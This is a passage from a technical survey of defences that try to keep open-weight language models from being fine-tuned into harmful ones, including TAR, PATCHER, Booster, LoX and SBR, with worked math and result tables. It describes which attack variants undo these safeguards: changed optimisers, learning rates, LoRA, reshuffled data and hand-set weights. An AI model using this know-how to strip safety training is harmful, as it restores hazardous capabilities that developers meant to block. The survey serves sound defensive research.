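$$a_1 = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1.$$

The model's output is now correct for every input, and its loss is zero. A single training example is enough, since the loss is the same for both inputs. With a smaller step size of 0.1, the loss still falls by 19 per cent at each step and reaches a hundredth of its initial value in 22 steps.

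Rosati and colleagues add a second weight that handles an unrelated task. The attack doesn't change this weight, so the attacker also keeps a useful model.

A certificate that depended only on mutual information would have to give the same lower bound on recovery time for every model with zero information. This model recovers in one step, so the bound cannot exceed one, and a bound of one merely says that the attacker has to train at all. (The mutual information between the weights and the harmful data, a separate measure that matters for filtered training data, can also be zero in this example.)

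This task is far easier than learning to make a weapon, which nobody does from one example, and it doesn't show that a real model with noised activations would recover in one step. But a proof that excludes easy cases has to specify what makes a case hard. That requires an assumption about how the model learns, which mutual information at release does not provide.

### Two empty models that respond differently

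In another example, the model has two weights and computes $Z = abX$. A developer trains the output towards zero by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$, to remove its information about the label. The weights $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ both minimise this loss. Both models output 0 for every input, so their outputs contain no information about the label.

The attacker's loss is now $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$, and its gradient is

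$$\big( (ab - 1)\,b, \;\; (ab - 1)\,a \big).$$

At $(0, 1)$ the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so one step of size 1 moves the weights to $(1, 1)$ and solves the task. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves the weights. Both models score equally well on the developer's training objective, so which one the developer releases may depend on where training started.

The model at $(0, 0)$ is not safe either. An attacker who has the weights can change them by hand, and setting both to 0.1 restores a gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the product $ab$ then exceeds 0.99 after eight steps.

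The two models differ in the derivative of the representation with respect to the weights, which is how much the representation would change if the weights moved slightly. For $aX$ that derivative is $X$, even when $a$ is zero. For $abX$ the derivative with respect to $a$ is $bX$, which equals $X$ in one model and zero in the other. A gradient step depends on these derivatives, and the representation at release does not determine them. An attacker does not have to decode the label from the released representation, because the training examples include both inputs and answers.

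The same can happen in larger models. Rosati and colleagues consider a layer that multiplies fixed features of the input by a matrix and adds a constant. Setting the matrix to zero makes the output identical for every input, so it contains no information about the label. But this does not change the layer's derivatives with respect to its weights at all.

RepNoise trains the activations on harmful text to resemble noise at every layer. The input text still reaches the first layer intact, so a deep network may be able to relearn useful features from it even if the noised activations contain none. A measure of information cannot be used to determine how much training this would take.

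Rosati and colleagues also tried a version of this with Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze it and attached a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. One matrix in the classifier was zero, so every article produced the same output. They made copies that differed only in the scale of another frozen matrix. All the copies had identical outputs and zero information. However, the typical attack needed one update to reach 70 per cent accuracy at full scale and 306 updates at one-fiftieth scale. An attacker could remove that delay by raising the learning rate 2,500-fold.

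### Removal as an obstacle

Rosati and colleagues object to treating zero information as a guarantee by itself, but they do not conclude that removing information is useless. Removal can raise the loss from which an attack starts or change how the model responds to training, and either may slow the attacker. A guarantee would also need a limit on how much progress an attacker can make throughout training. Derivatives measured at release would not be enough to establish that limit, because they change as the model learns.

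One of their experiments shows such a slowdown. They taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics, and then trained its representations of two topics to resemble those of the other two. Its accuracy at telling the first two apart fell to 53 per cent, close to guessing, while its accuracy on the other two was 96 per cent. Relearning the distinction took about 250 updates. A copy that had never learned the task needed only about 75, although it was also much worse at the other topics. The slowdown was not robust, since in one run a reparameterisation that left every output unchanged cut relearning from 280 updates to 25.

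## TAR: training against simulated attacks

A model's activations at release do not determine how it will respond to training. A developer can observe that response by attacking the model before release, then adjust the weights so that the same attack works less well. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They tried to prevent BERT-style models, a small and older kind of language model, from learning a two-way classification task on gender-bias data. They adapted meta-learning, an existing technique that searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), instead searches for starting weights from which the model learns the blocked task badly. An inner loop simulates the attacker's fine-tuning, and an outer loop changes the starting weights to raise the attacker's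 loss.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a chat model with 8 billion weights, using a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

### One round of training

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with fixed random vectors, and they also train it on harmless text, which preserves its language ability. This step alone lowers accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 27 per cent, close to random guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it back to 62 per cent on average.

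The second phase repeats one cycle 750 times. The trainer picks simulated attacks from a small set, which for biology contains three data sources at two learning rates each. It runs each attack for 64 steps and computes a tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights, using hazardous text that the simulated attacks did not train on. It then discards the attacked weights and updates the original ones to reduce that loss. The full objective is

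$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[ L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $A(\theta)$ is the model that attack $A$ produces, and the two constants $\lambda$ weight the terms. The retain loss preserves general ability. It combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with a penalty on how far its activations on that text drift from those of the safeguarded starting model.

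To save computing power, the trainer takes several measurements along each simulated path, for example at every fourth step. A 64-step path then supplies 16 attacks of different lengths, though they all begin with the same steps.

### Losses for knowledge and refusal

In MLAC, the outer loop raises the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, the error rose sharply during the first few simulated steps but stayed low at later ones, so the defense would barely hinder an attacker who kept training. Training can also become unstable when it raises a prediction error without limit.

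For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next word fragments. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible fragments, so entropy peaks at about 11.76, when all of them are equally likely. By the end of TAR training, the model's entropy stayed near this peak through all 64 steps of the simulated attacks.

For refusals, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. This loss is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request more strongly than a reference model does. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop looks for starting weights that keep the model favouring refusals after the attack.

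### Passing gradients back through the attack

The trainer computes the loss at the attacked weights but has to change the original ones. If every simulated step is plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives the exact relation:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1}) \, \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K).$$

The gradient on the right is taken at the attacked weights $\theta_K$. The gradient on the left measures how the same loss responds to changes in the original weights. Each $H_t$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Computing this product over 64 steps may not be feasible for a model with billions of weights. TAR omits the bracketed factors and applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original ones, as if the attack shifted the weights by the same amount wherever they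 started.

This shortcut ignores how an attacker's training can shrink the effect of the defender's changes. Suppose a model has one weight, and each attack step closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the harmful solution. If the defender moves the starting weight, about 53 per cent of that change is left after 64 attack steps and less than 1 per cent after 500, but the shortcut counts the change in full in both cases. Large models have many solutions, and the starting weights can affect which one training reaches. But wherever an attacker's training converges as in this example, a long attack erases nearly all of the defender's adjustment.

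### Results on Llama 3

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They ran 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. The attacks lasted 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. They repeated each attack three times with different random seeds. In the table, general knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, excluding those related to the safeguard. Guessing scores 25 per cent on every test.

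| Safeguard | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Four unlearning methods without simulated attacks averaged between 61 and 66 per cent accuracy after the biology attacks. A version of MLAC adapted to language models averaged 51 per cent, but its general knowledge score was 49 per cent. So TAR was much more resistant than the alternatives, but it lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. The biology model lost about 30 per cent of its general knowledge accuracy above chance, a large loss for a developer whose model competes on general ability. With a quarter of the weight on tamper resistance, the loss was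 under 5 points and average accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9 per cent.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After ten passes of training on 541 harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 64 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. Before any attack, it complied with 31 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

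The average for biology conceals a wide spread. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30 per cent or below, including attacks with biology texts that TAR had never trained on. The other eight reached between 43 and 68 per cent:

| What differed from the simulated attacks | Accuracy after the two attacks |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | 43% and 44% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 53% and 52% |
| Learning rate | 60% and 61% |
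| LoRA instead of training all weights | 68% and 62% |

During training, every simulated attack used the same optimiser and schedule, used one of two learning rates, and updated all the weights. Seven of the eight successful attacks changed just one of these settings. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, and the best one came within three points of the undefended model's score.

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low, the attack also left the model with low general ability, so the attacker did not get a useful model. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report general ability after the attacks that succeeded, but a model that answers 68 per cent of WMDP-Bio correctly can still read questions and use what it knows.

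### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that the safeguards held after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They ran 28 biology attacks, most 1,000 steps long and two 5,000, after which the model's accuracy averaged 31.3 per cent. The published version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. It leaves out the 5,000-step attacks, shortens the rest to 500 steps and reduces the attacker's assumed budget to match.

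The change followed a retest by Qi and colleagues, who found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attack data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With the seeds corrected, they repeated one 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs. They also found a good deal of hazardous text in the supposedly harmless training data, so they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

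Reshuffling the data was enough to undermine the claim of resistance to 1,000 steps, even though it is about the smallest change an attacker could make and most training software does it by default.

### An average over sampled attacks

Training with TAR lowers an average over the attacks in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, at steps up to $K = 64$. A low average does not guarantee that every nearby path is blocked. Even at the lowest possible average, the model could become harmful at step 65, or under an optimiser or dataset that the trainer never sampled, because the objective does not depend on any of these. The same limitation applies to other defences that simulate attacks, such as CTRAP, which Zloczower and colleagues describe as simulating a single harmful step and training the resulting model to collapse.

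Resistance can still extend beyond the simulated attacks, as it did in most of TAR's tests. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer. This trend is useful evidence about similar attacks, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

If 100 attacks drawn at random from some distribution all fail, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of attacks from that distribution would succeed. But attackers don't choose at random, and they can search for an attack that works, either within that distribution or outside it.

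Developers can also add successful attacks to the set simulated in training. An early version of TAR failed against a 500-step attack that trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases, which raised biology accuracy to 59 per cent. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the training set, accuracy under the 500-step attack fell to 30 per cent, and average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 45 to 35 per cent. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but developers can use it only before they release the weights.

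### Longer simulations with PATCHER

Perhaps 64 steps are simply too few. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, tests this with a method called PATCHER. Longer simulations are expensive in TAR because every update to the defence needs a fresh attack. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, the attack vector $\delta$. It then reuses that vector for 1,000 defence updates, each of which lowers

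$$\alpha \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack vector is added to its weights, and the second does the same without the attack vector. The main experiments weight them equally. PATCHER simulates a new attack every 1,000 updates, 15 times in all. Each attack takes 300 steps, so 15,000 defence updates require 4,500 simulated steps, compared with 4.5 million if it simulated a new attack for every update. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

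PATCHER's developers also analyse the mismatch between the simulated attack, of length $T_{\text{train}}$, and the real one, of length $T_{\text{test}}$. The ideal defence update would follow the gradient of the safe loss after the real attack, taken with respect to the original weights. The developer can only approximate this gradient. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the error divided by the size of the true gradient. For small learning rates $\eta$, they prove that

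$$\sigma \le \eta \big( M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G \, (T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) \big) + O(\eta^2).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ are upper limits on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, respectively. $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe gradient, and $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible as the learning rate shrinks. The second term in the brackets accounts for the mismatch in length between the simulated and real attacks, and it disappears when they are equally long. A similar result shows that reusing an attack vector adds only an error proportional to $\eta^2$.

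### The limits of the bound

The first term in the brackets remains even when the two lengths match. It comes from the same shortcut that TAR uses to pass gradients back, and it grows with the length of the attack. The full bound in the proof, for matching lengths $T$, is

$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_-)^{-T} - 1.$$

If $\eta M_-$ is 0.001, this exceeds 1 after about 700 steps. Beyond that point, the bound no longer guarantees that a defence update points in a helpful direction, no matter how accurately the developer simulates the attack.

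The bound also explains little of PATCHER's success. In the experiments, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved resistance to attacks of 2,000 steps. This change only reduces the mismatch from 1,950 steps to 1,700, which lowers the simplified bound by at most 13 per cent. The true error may have fallen much more than the bound, but the proof doesn't show that.

A more basic limitation is that the proof fixes most of the attacker's choices. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same harmful data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent, and that both stay in a region where the curvature limits hold. Even under these assumptions, the result covers only the accuracy of a single defence update. The bound is not a certificate of robustness, because an accurate gradient does not ensure that training reaches weights at which the attack fails.

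### PATCHER under different attacks

The standard test attack trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model fully answered, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51 | 21 |
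| Harmful examples from another dataset (Toxic-DPO) | 57 | 48 |
| Twice the learning rate | 57 | 45 |
| Five times the learning rate | 80 | 64 |
| Another optimiser (RMSProp) | 56 | 45 |
| DPO first, then ordinary fine-tuning | 41 | 42 |

PATCHER cut compliance by more than half under the standard attack, which was nearly seven times as long as the simulated ones. It also kept its lead when the developers varied the number of steps on a fixed dataset. So longer simulations seem to help against longer attacks of the same kind. But most of the advantage disappeared when the attack differed in some other way, and all of it disappeared against one DPO attack. Simulating more than 300 steps brought diminishing returns, which PATCHER's developers attribute to differences between the simulated and real data that send the two attacks along different paths. They suggest adding other optimisers, learning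 rates and losses to the simulated attacks, which is the same kind of patching that TAR relied on.

Even the main result depends on which language model grades the answers. Qwen3-Max graded them for the figures above. When four other models graded answers under the standard attack, compliance after ordinary safety training was only 14 to 22 per cent, and PATCHER reduced it by about a quarter instead of more than half. All five graders ranked PATCHER first, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

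In the same tests, TAR scored 88 per cent under the standard attack, worse than ordinary safety training. This result is weak evidence of how TAR performs at full strength, because PATCHER's developers applied it to a model with no earlier safety training and used much smaller batches than Tamirisa and colleagues did.

### A learned attacker

*AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), replaces the fixed list of simulated attacks with a second neural network that learns to attack. This network generates harmful LoRA add-ons for the model, and training alternates between making the add-ons more damaging and making the model withstand them. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the add-ons depend on the model's activations, so the attacks can change as the defence improves.

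A learned attacker may find weaknesses that a developer would not think to simulate. But a model that resists the attacker's add-ons may still be vulnerable to damaging changes that the attacker failed to find. The add-ons are also low-rank, so they can change each weight matrix only along a limited number of directions, while someone with the released weights can train every weight without that restriction.

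## Booster and LoX: resistance along chosen directions in weight space

TAR and PATCHER use a lot of computing power to simulate attacks, and both work best when the real attack resembles the simulated one. Booster and LoX need much less computing power. They assume that only a few of the billions of directions in weight space matter much for safety, so a defence can concentrate on those. Booster targets the direction in which harmful training first pushes the model, while LoX targets the directions in which safety training has already moved it.

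### A penalty on one harmful step

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), a team that includes all three of Vaccine's developers, observed that harmful fine-tuning quickly lowers a model's loss on harmful examples, even those outside the training data. Fine-tuning on film reviews slightly raises that loss. So they looked for weights from which the loss on harmful examples falls slowly.

During safety training, Booster simulates one step of fixed length $\alpha$ against the harmful gradient and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss:

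$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \, \frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert}\right) \right].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.7, the penalty is $0.3\lambda$. The formula does not require the harmful loss to be high. The Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary safety training, but its loss fell more slowly under attack.

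Each Booster update needs three gradients: those of the safety loss, the harmful loss, and the harmful loss after the simulated step. Like TAR, it leaves out the terms that involve the Hessian. Training took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary safety training.

When $\alpha$ is small, the expression in brackets is close to $\alpha \lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert$, so Booster, like sharpness-aware unlearning, mainly rewards a shallow slope at the released weights, though the slope may be much steeper farther away. In the earlier two-weight model $Z = abX$, a simulated step of length 0.1 from $(0, 1)$ lowers the attacker's loss by 0.095. The same step from $(0.01, 0.01)$ lowers it by only 0.006, so Booster's penalty would strongly favour those weights. Yet an attacker who starts there with a step size of 0.5 brings $ab$ above 0.99 in 14 steps, compared with three steps from $(0,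 1)$.

### Booster's results

Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 by fine-tuning it on film reviews, 10 per cent of which they had replaced with harmful examples. The table gives the harmful scores, measured as in the Vaccine tests.

| Examples in the attack | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
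| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster clearly outperformed Vaccine in these tests, but its protection weakened as the attack dataset grew. Every attack made 20 passes over its data, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. The largest attack, with only 250 harmful examples, brought the Booster model two-thirds of the way to the undefended model's score.

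The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, compared with 31.8 without the simulated step. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulation, but with 20 the defended model's harmful score was 54.0.

Lu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they tested Booster on Llama 3.1 with the same data mix. It scored 59.8, compared with 67.8 for ordinary safety training. When they replaced the film reviews with maths problems, Booster did not help. They used Booster's published settings, which may not suit the newer model, but a defence that needs careful tuning for each model is harder to rely on. Longer training weakens Booster further.

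### Moving further along the safety update

LoX needs no training at all. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take a model's weights from before and after safety training and subtract one from the other. For each weight matrix, the difference $\Delta W$ records what safety training changed. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta W$ into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. LoX keeps the $k$ largest patterns and adds them again, scaled by a factor $\alpha$:

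$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha \, \text{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

Suppose the patterns have sizes 4, 1 and 0.5. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX increases the first to 9 and leaves the others alone. The main experiments also used $\alpha = 1.25$, but with $k = 6$, the smallest number of patterns that could reproduce the model's safety on their own.

The method is based on a correlation. After Perin and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on maths problems, the largest patterns made up a smaller share of the total weight change. The models in which this share fell most also lost the most safety.

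They then fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama 2, with and without LoX, on five datasets. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that succeeded afterwards.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| 10 examples that teach an obedient persona | 84 | 42 |
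| 100 harmful examples (Pure Bad) | 63 | 9 |

These are large improvements for a method that takes only a little arithmetic, and accuracy on the maths task fell by just 0.6 points. Results were worse on other models. On a version of Llama 2 with about a third as much safety training data, LoX raised the persona attack's success rate from 69 to 81 per cent. On Mistral, another open model, it lowered the success rate after Alpaca training only from 69 to 66 per cent. LoX also gave no benefit at the highest learning rate tested on maths problems. A developer cannot compensate by extrapolating further, because a large enough $\alpha$ makes the model write nonsense. One Mistral model did so before $\alpha$ reached 1.25, and Perin and colleagues had to use 0.5.

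The LoX paper explains the method's benefit with a map of attack success around the model. The original model lies in a narrow safe region, and LoX moves it to a wide, flat one. The map covers only the LoX direction and the average direction of earlier fine-tuning runs, so it cannot show whether the model is also safe in other directions.

Another limitation of LoX is that developers of open models often publish the base model too. Perin and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has an unaligned version does not need to attack the aligned one.

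### Whether safety has directions of its own

LoX's developers call the directions of the largest patterns the safety subspace. If these directions carried safety and little else, a developer could protect them without affecting the rest of the model. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights.

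In one experiment, each model was fine-tuned separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, and each resulting weight change was reduced to the part that lay along the main directions of the safety or alignment update. This part made up the same share of the useful change as of the harmful one. Keeping it made the maths model better at maths, and the harmful model more harmful, than keeping a random part of the same size. So any training seems to have a strong effect along these main directions.

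A second experiment used a model trained on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data. Removing the main alignment directions from the weight change reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but it reduced maths ability faster. The paper also measures how much the useful, harmful and safety updates overlapped. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and safety updates should overlap most, since one undoes the other, but their overlap was never the highest of the three pairs.

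These experiments are good evidence against filters that try to remove harm by deleting a few directions from an update. They also cast doubt on the explanation that LoX works by strengthening something specific to safety, but they don't refute the LoX results, because LoX amplifies a change without separating safety from everything else. The experiments tested only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable in some more complicated way.

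### Blocking the place where refusal was found

Blocking changes to the part of a model that computes its refusals may not preserve them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with layers instead of directions in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples, after which the models almost never refused. They then replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model. From a certain depth onwards, this restored refusal, which suggested that the damage lay in the layers up to that point.

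Next they repeated the attack with all of those layers frozen, which on Llama 3.1 meant 18 of the 32. After the attack, Llama 3.1 refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, down from at least 92 per cent before it, and refusal stayed near zero on the other five models too. The training had damaged refusal in the later layers instead. In Llama 3.1, the depth at which putting back the original activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

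Freezing layers helped somewhat. On Llama 3.1, it preserved refusal against 10 harmful examples but not against 25. A separate safety classifier also rated fewer answers as unsafe on all six models. But only someone who controls the training run can freeze layers, so an attacker with released weights could leave them unfrozen.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair attacked models by removing the two largest patterns from the attacker's weight change. After short attacks, this restored refusal to between 76 and 100 per cent on four models. On Llama 3.1, the repair restored refusal to about a third of its original rate after longer attacks, and failed completely when the attacker spread the change over more patterns.

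*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed to target a small region. It builds on earlier findings that a model's activations have one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying, suppress only one of these directions. HARC trains the model so that harmful text activates both. On Llama 3.1, this cut the average success score of four kinds of jailbreak from 0.43 to 0.09 with almost no loss of general ability.

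Chua and colleagues did not design HARC to withstand changes to the weights, but they tested it against harmful fine-tuning. Its resistance fell to the undefended model's level within about 160 harmful examples, much as it did with ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, which redirects the model's entire activations on harmful text at two layers, resisted partially up to about 400 examples, which is still a very small attack. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to HARC's narrow target, since an attacker only has to disturb the small region that the defence changed. If they are right, the same narrowness that preserves general ability also makes HARC easy to undo. The comparison covers one model and methods that differ in several ways, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it.

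### Directions that a defence leaves free

Lu and colleagues offer a general argument against defences that block particular directions. Harmful directions are so common, they say, that an optimiser can always find others at right angles to the blocked ones. To show this, they restrict the attacker's change to a weight matrix to the form

$$\Delta W = B A^{\top},$$

where $A$ is a fixed random vector and training can change only $B$. This leaves the attacker a tiny random part of the space.

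The argument has two steps. First, two such changes with different random vectors are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is the cosine between the two $A$ vectors multiplied by the cosine between the two $B$ vectors, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions have cosines near zero. Second, each random choice almost certainly lets the attacker make some progress. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to $W$, the gradient with respect to $B$ is $GA$. When $G$ is nonzero, a random $A$ has zero probability of giving $GA = 0$, because the vectors that do so form a lower-dimensional subspace. A small enough gradient descent step in $B$ therefore lowers the harmful loss.

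In an experiment on Llama 3.1, all eight random choices restored harmful behaviour, with harmful scores above 65. The cosine similarities between the resulting weight changes were all below 0.01 in absolute value.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the harmful gradient is not zero and that the attacker takes a small step. When a defence blocks some directions, the proof also assumes that part of the gradient lies outside them. Lu and colleagues consider this almost certain because a defence built from limited data can cover only a few directions. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since the blocked directions might contain the whole gradient.

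The larger gap is that making some progress towards a harmful model does not guarantee reaching one. Suppose the harmful loss is $(a - 1)^2 + 0.1(b - 1)^2$ and the model counts as harmful when this falls below 0.5. Training starts at $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 1.1, and a defence prevents $a$ from changing. The attacker can still lower the loss by changing $b$, but never below 1, so the defence works even though it leaves a downhill direction unblocked. Lu and colleagues accept that their proof covers only the start of training and rely on the eight trials for the rest. Those trials are strong evidence that an ordinary safety-trained model has many harmful directions, but none of the reported trials used a model trained with Booster.

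The argument also fits Booster less well than they suggest, because Booster doesn't forbid any direction. To the extent that it makes the harmful gradient small, it makes the slope small in every direction, since the slope is steepest along the gradient. An attacker who moves at right angles to the gradient gains nothing at first. Booster's weakness is that its penalty applies only at the released weights and only to the developer's harmful examples, and the slope can grow as soon as the weights move.

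### An anchor at the last layer

Lu and colleagues propose their own defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which constrains the model's output end instead of its weights. Just before a language model chooses its next word fragment, it compresses everything it has computed into one vector, the final hidden state. Before fine-tuning, SBR records this vector for a few harmful requests, called anchors. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty for any change:

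$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2 \text{ over the anchors } x.$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the recorded vector and $h_\theta(x)$ is the current one. If the current vector still matches the recorded one, the model should begin its answer with a refusal, however the earlier layers have changed.

With eight anchors, SBR reduced the average harmful score across four tasks from 70.7 to 5.7. A single anchor worked nearly as well on film reviews. The same penalty left a score of 5.8 when applied to the last layer, but 55.9 when applied to layer 30 of 32. This difference fits the results of Lee and colleagues, since any layers after the constrained one can still learn to produce harmful answers.

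SBR does not meet the standard that its developers apply to other defences. Eight anchors fix about 33,000 numbers in a model with 8 billion weights, so by their argument the model should have many ways to satisfy the penalty and still become harmful on other requests. They reply that harmful requests lie close together in the final layer, so holding one in place should hold its neighbours too. Their measurements support this for the requests they sampled, but don't prove that it is still true when an attacker chooses training data to separate the requests from the anchors.

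SBR also works only if the company that runs the fine-tuning adds the penalty, so it cannot protect an open-weight model.

### How curvature bends harmless training

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, because random movement in such a large space should almost never shift the weights far along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument and explains why it fails.

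Suppose that $d$ of a model's $n$ dimensions are sensitive, meaning that small moves along them change the model's safe answers a lot. For a random update, the share of its squared length that falls in the sensitive subspace is about

$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

In a model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 sensitive dimensions would be one in every 8 million. If updates were random and the sensitivity of each direction stayed fixed, harmless training would hardly affect safety.

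But training follows the gradient, which changes direction as the weights move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the harmless task's loss at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $H$ be its Hessian. After a short training time $t$, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2 H g.$$

If $g$ has no component in the sensitive subspace, the first term does no damage, but the second term can still point into that subspace because curvature bends the path. Drift into the subspace then grows as $t^2$. Near a model that is optimal for safety, the safety loss grows as the square of this drift, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

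A model with two weights shows the effect. Let the task loss be $-x - xy$ and the safety loss $50y^2$, with both weights starting at zero. The first step changes only $x$, so the safety loss stays at zero. As $x$ grows, the task gradient also starts to change $y$. At training time $t = 0.1$, $y$ is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.00125. At $t = 0.2$, $y$ is about 0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.02, roughly 16 times as high.

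Springer and colleagues prove the fourth-power law under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend mainly on a few highly sensitive directions, the first gradient must almost entirely avoid them, and the curvature of the task loss must bend the training path into them. The law is a lower bound on the damage early in training, for a model whose starting weights are optimal for safety. The proof doesn't establish how long this early period lasts, and it treats training as a smooth path instead of separate steps.

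Their experiments test only part of this. On small Qwen and Llama models, they found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They also measured how much the weight change at the end of each training run overlapped with those directions. The overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They did not measure the curvature condition, which would take too much computing power, or check whether the loss grows as the fourth power of time. They also overstate the result when they say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. On Llama, two harmless datasets left the score at 1.10 after LoRA training, compared with 1.11 before.

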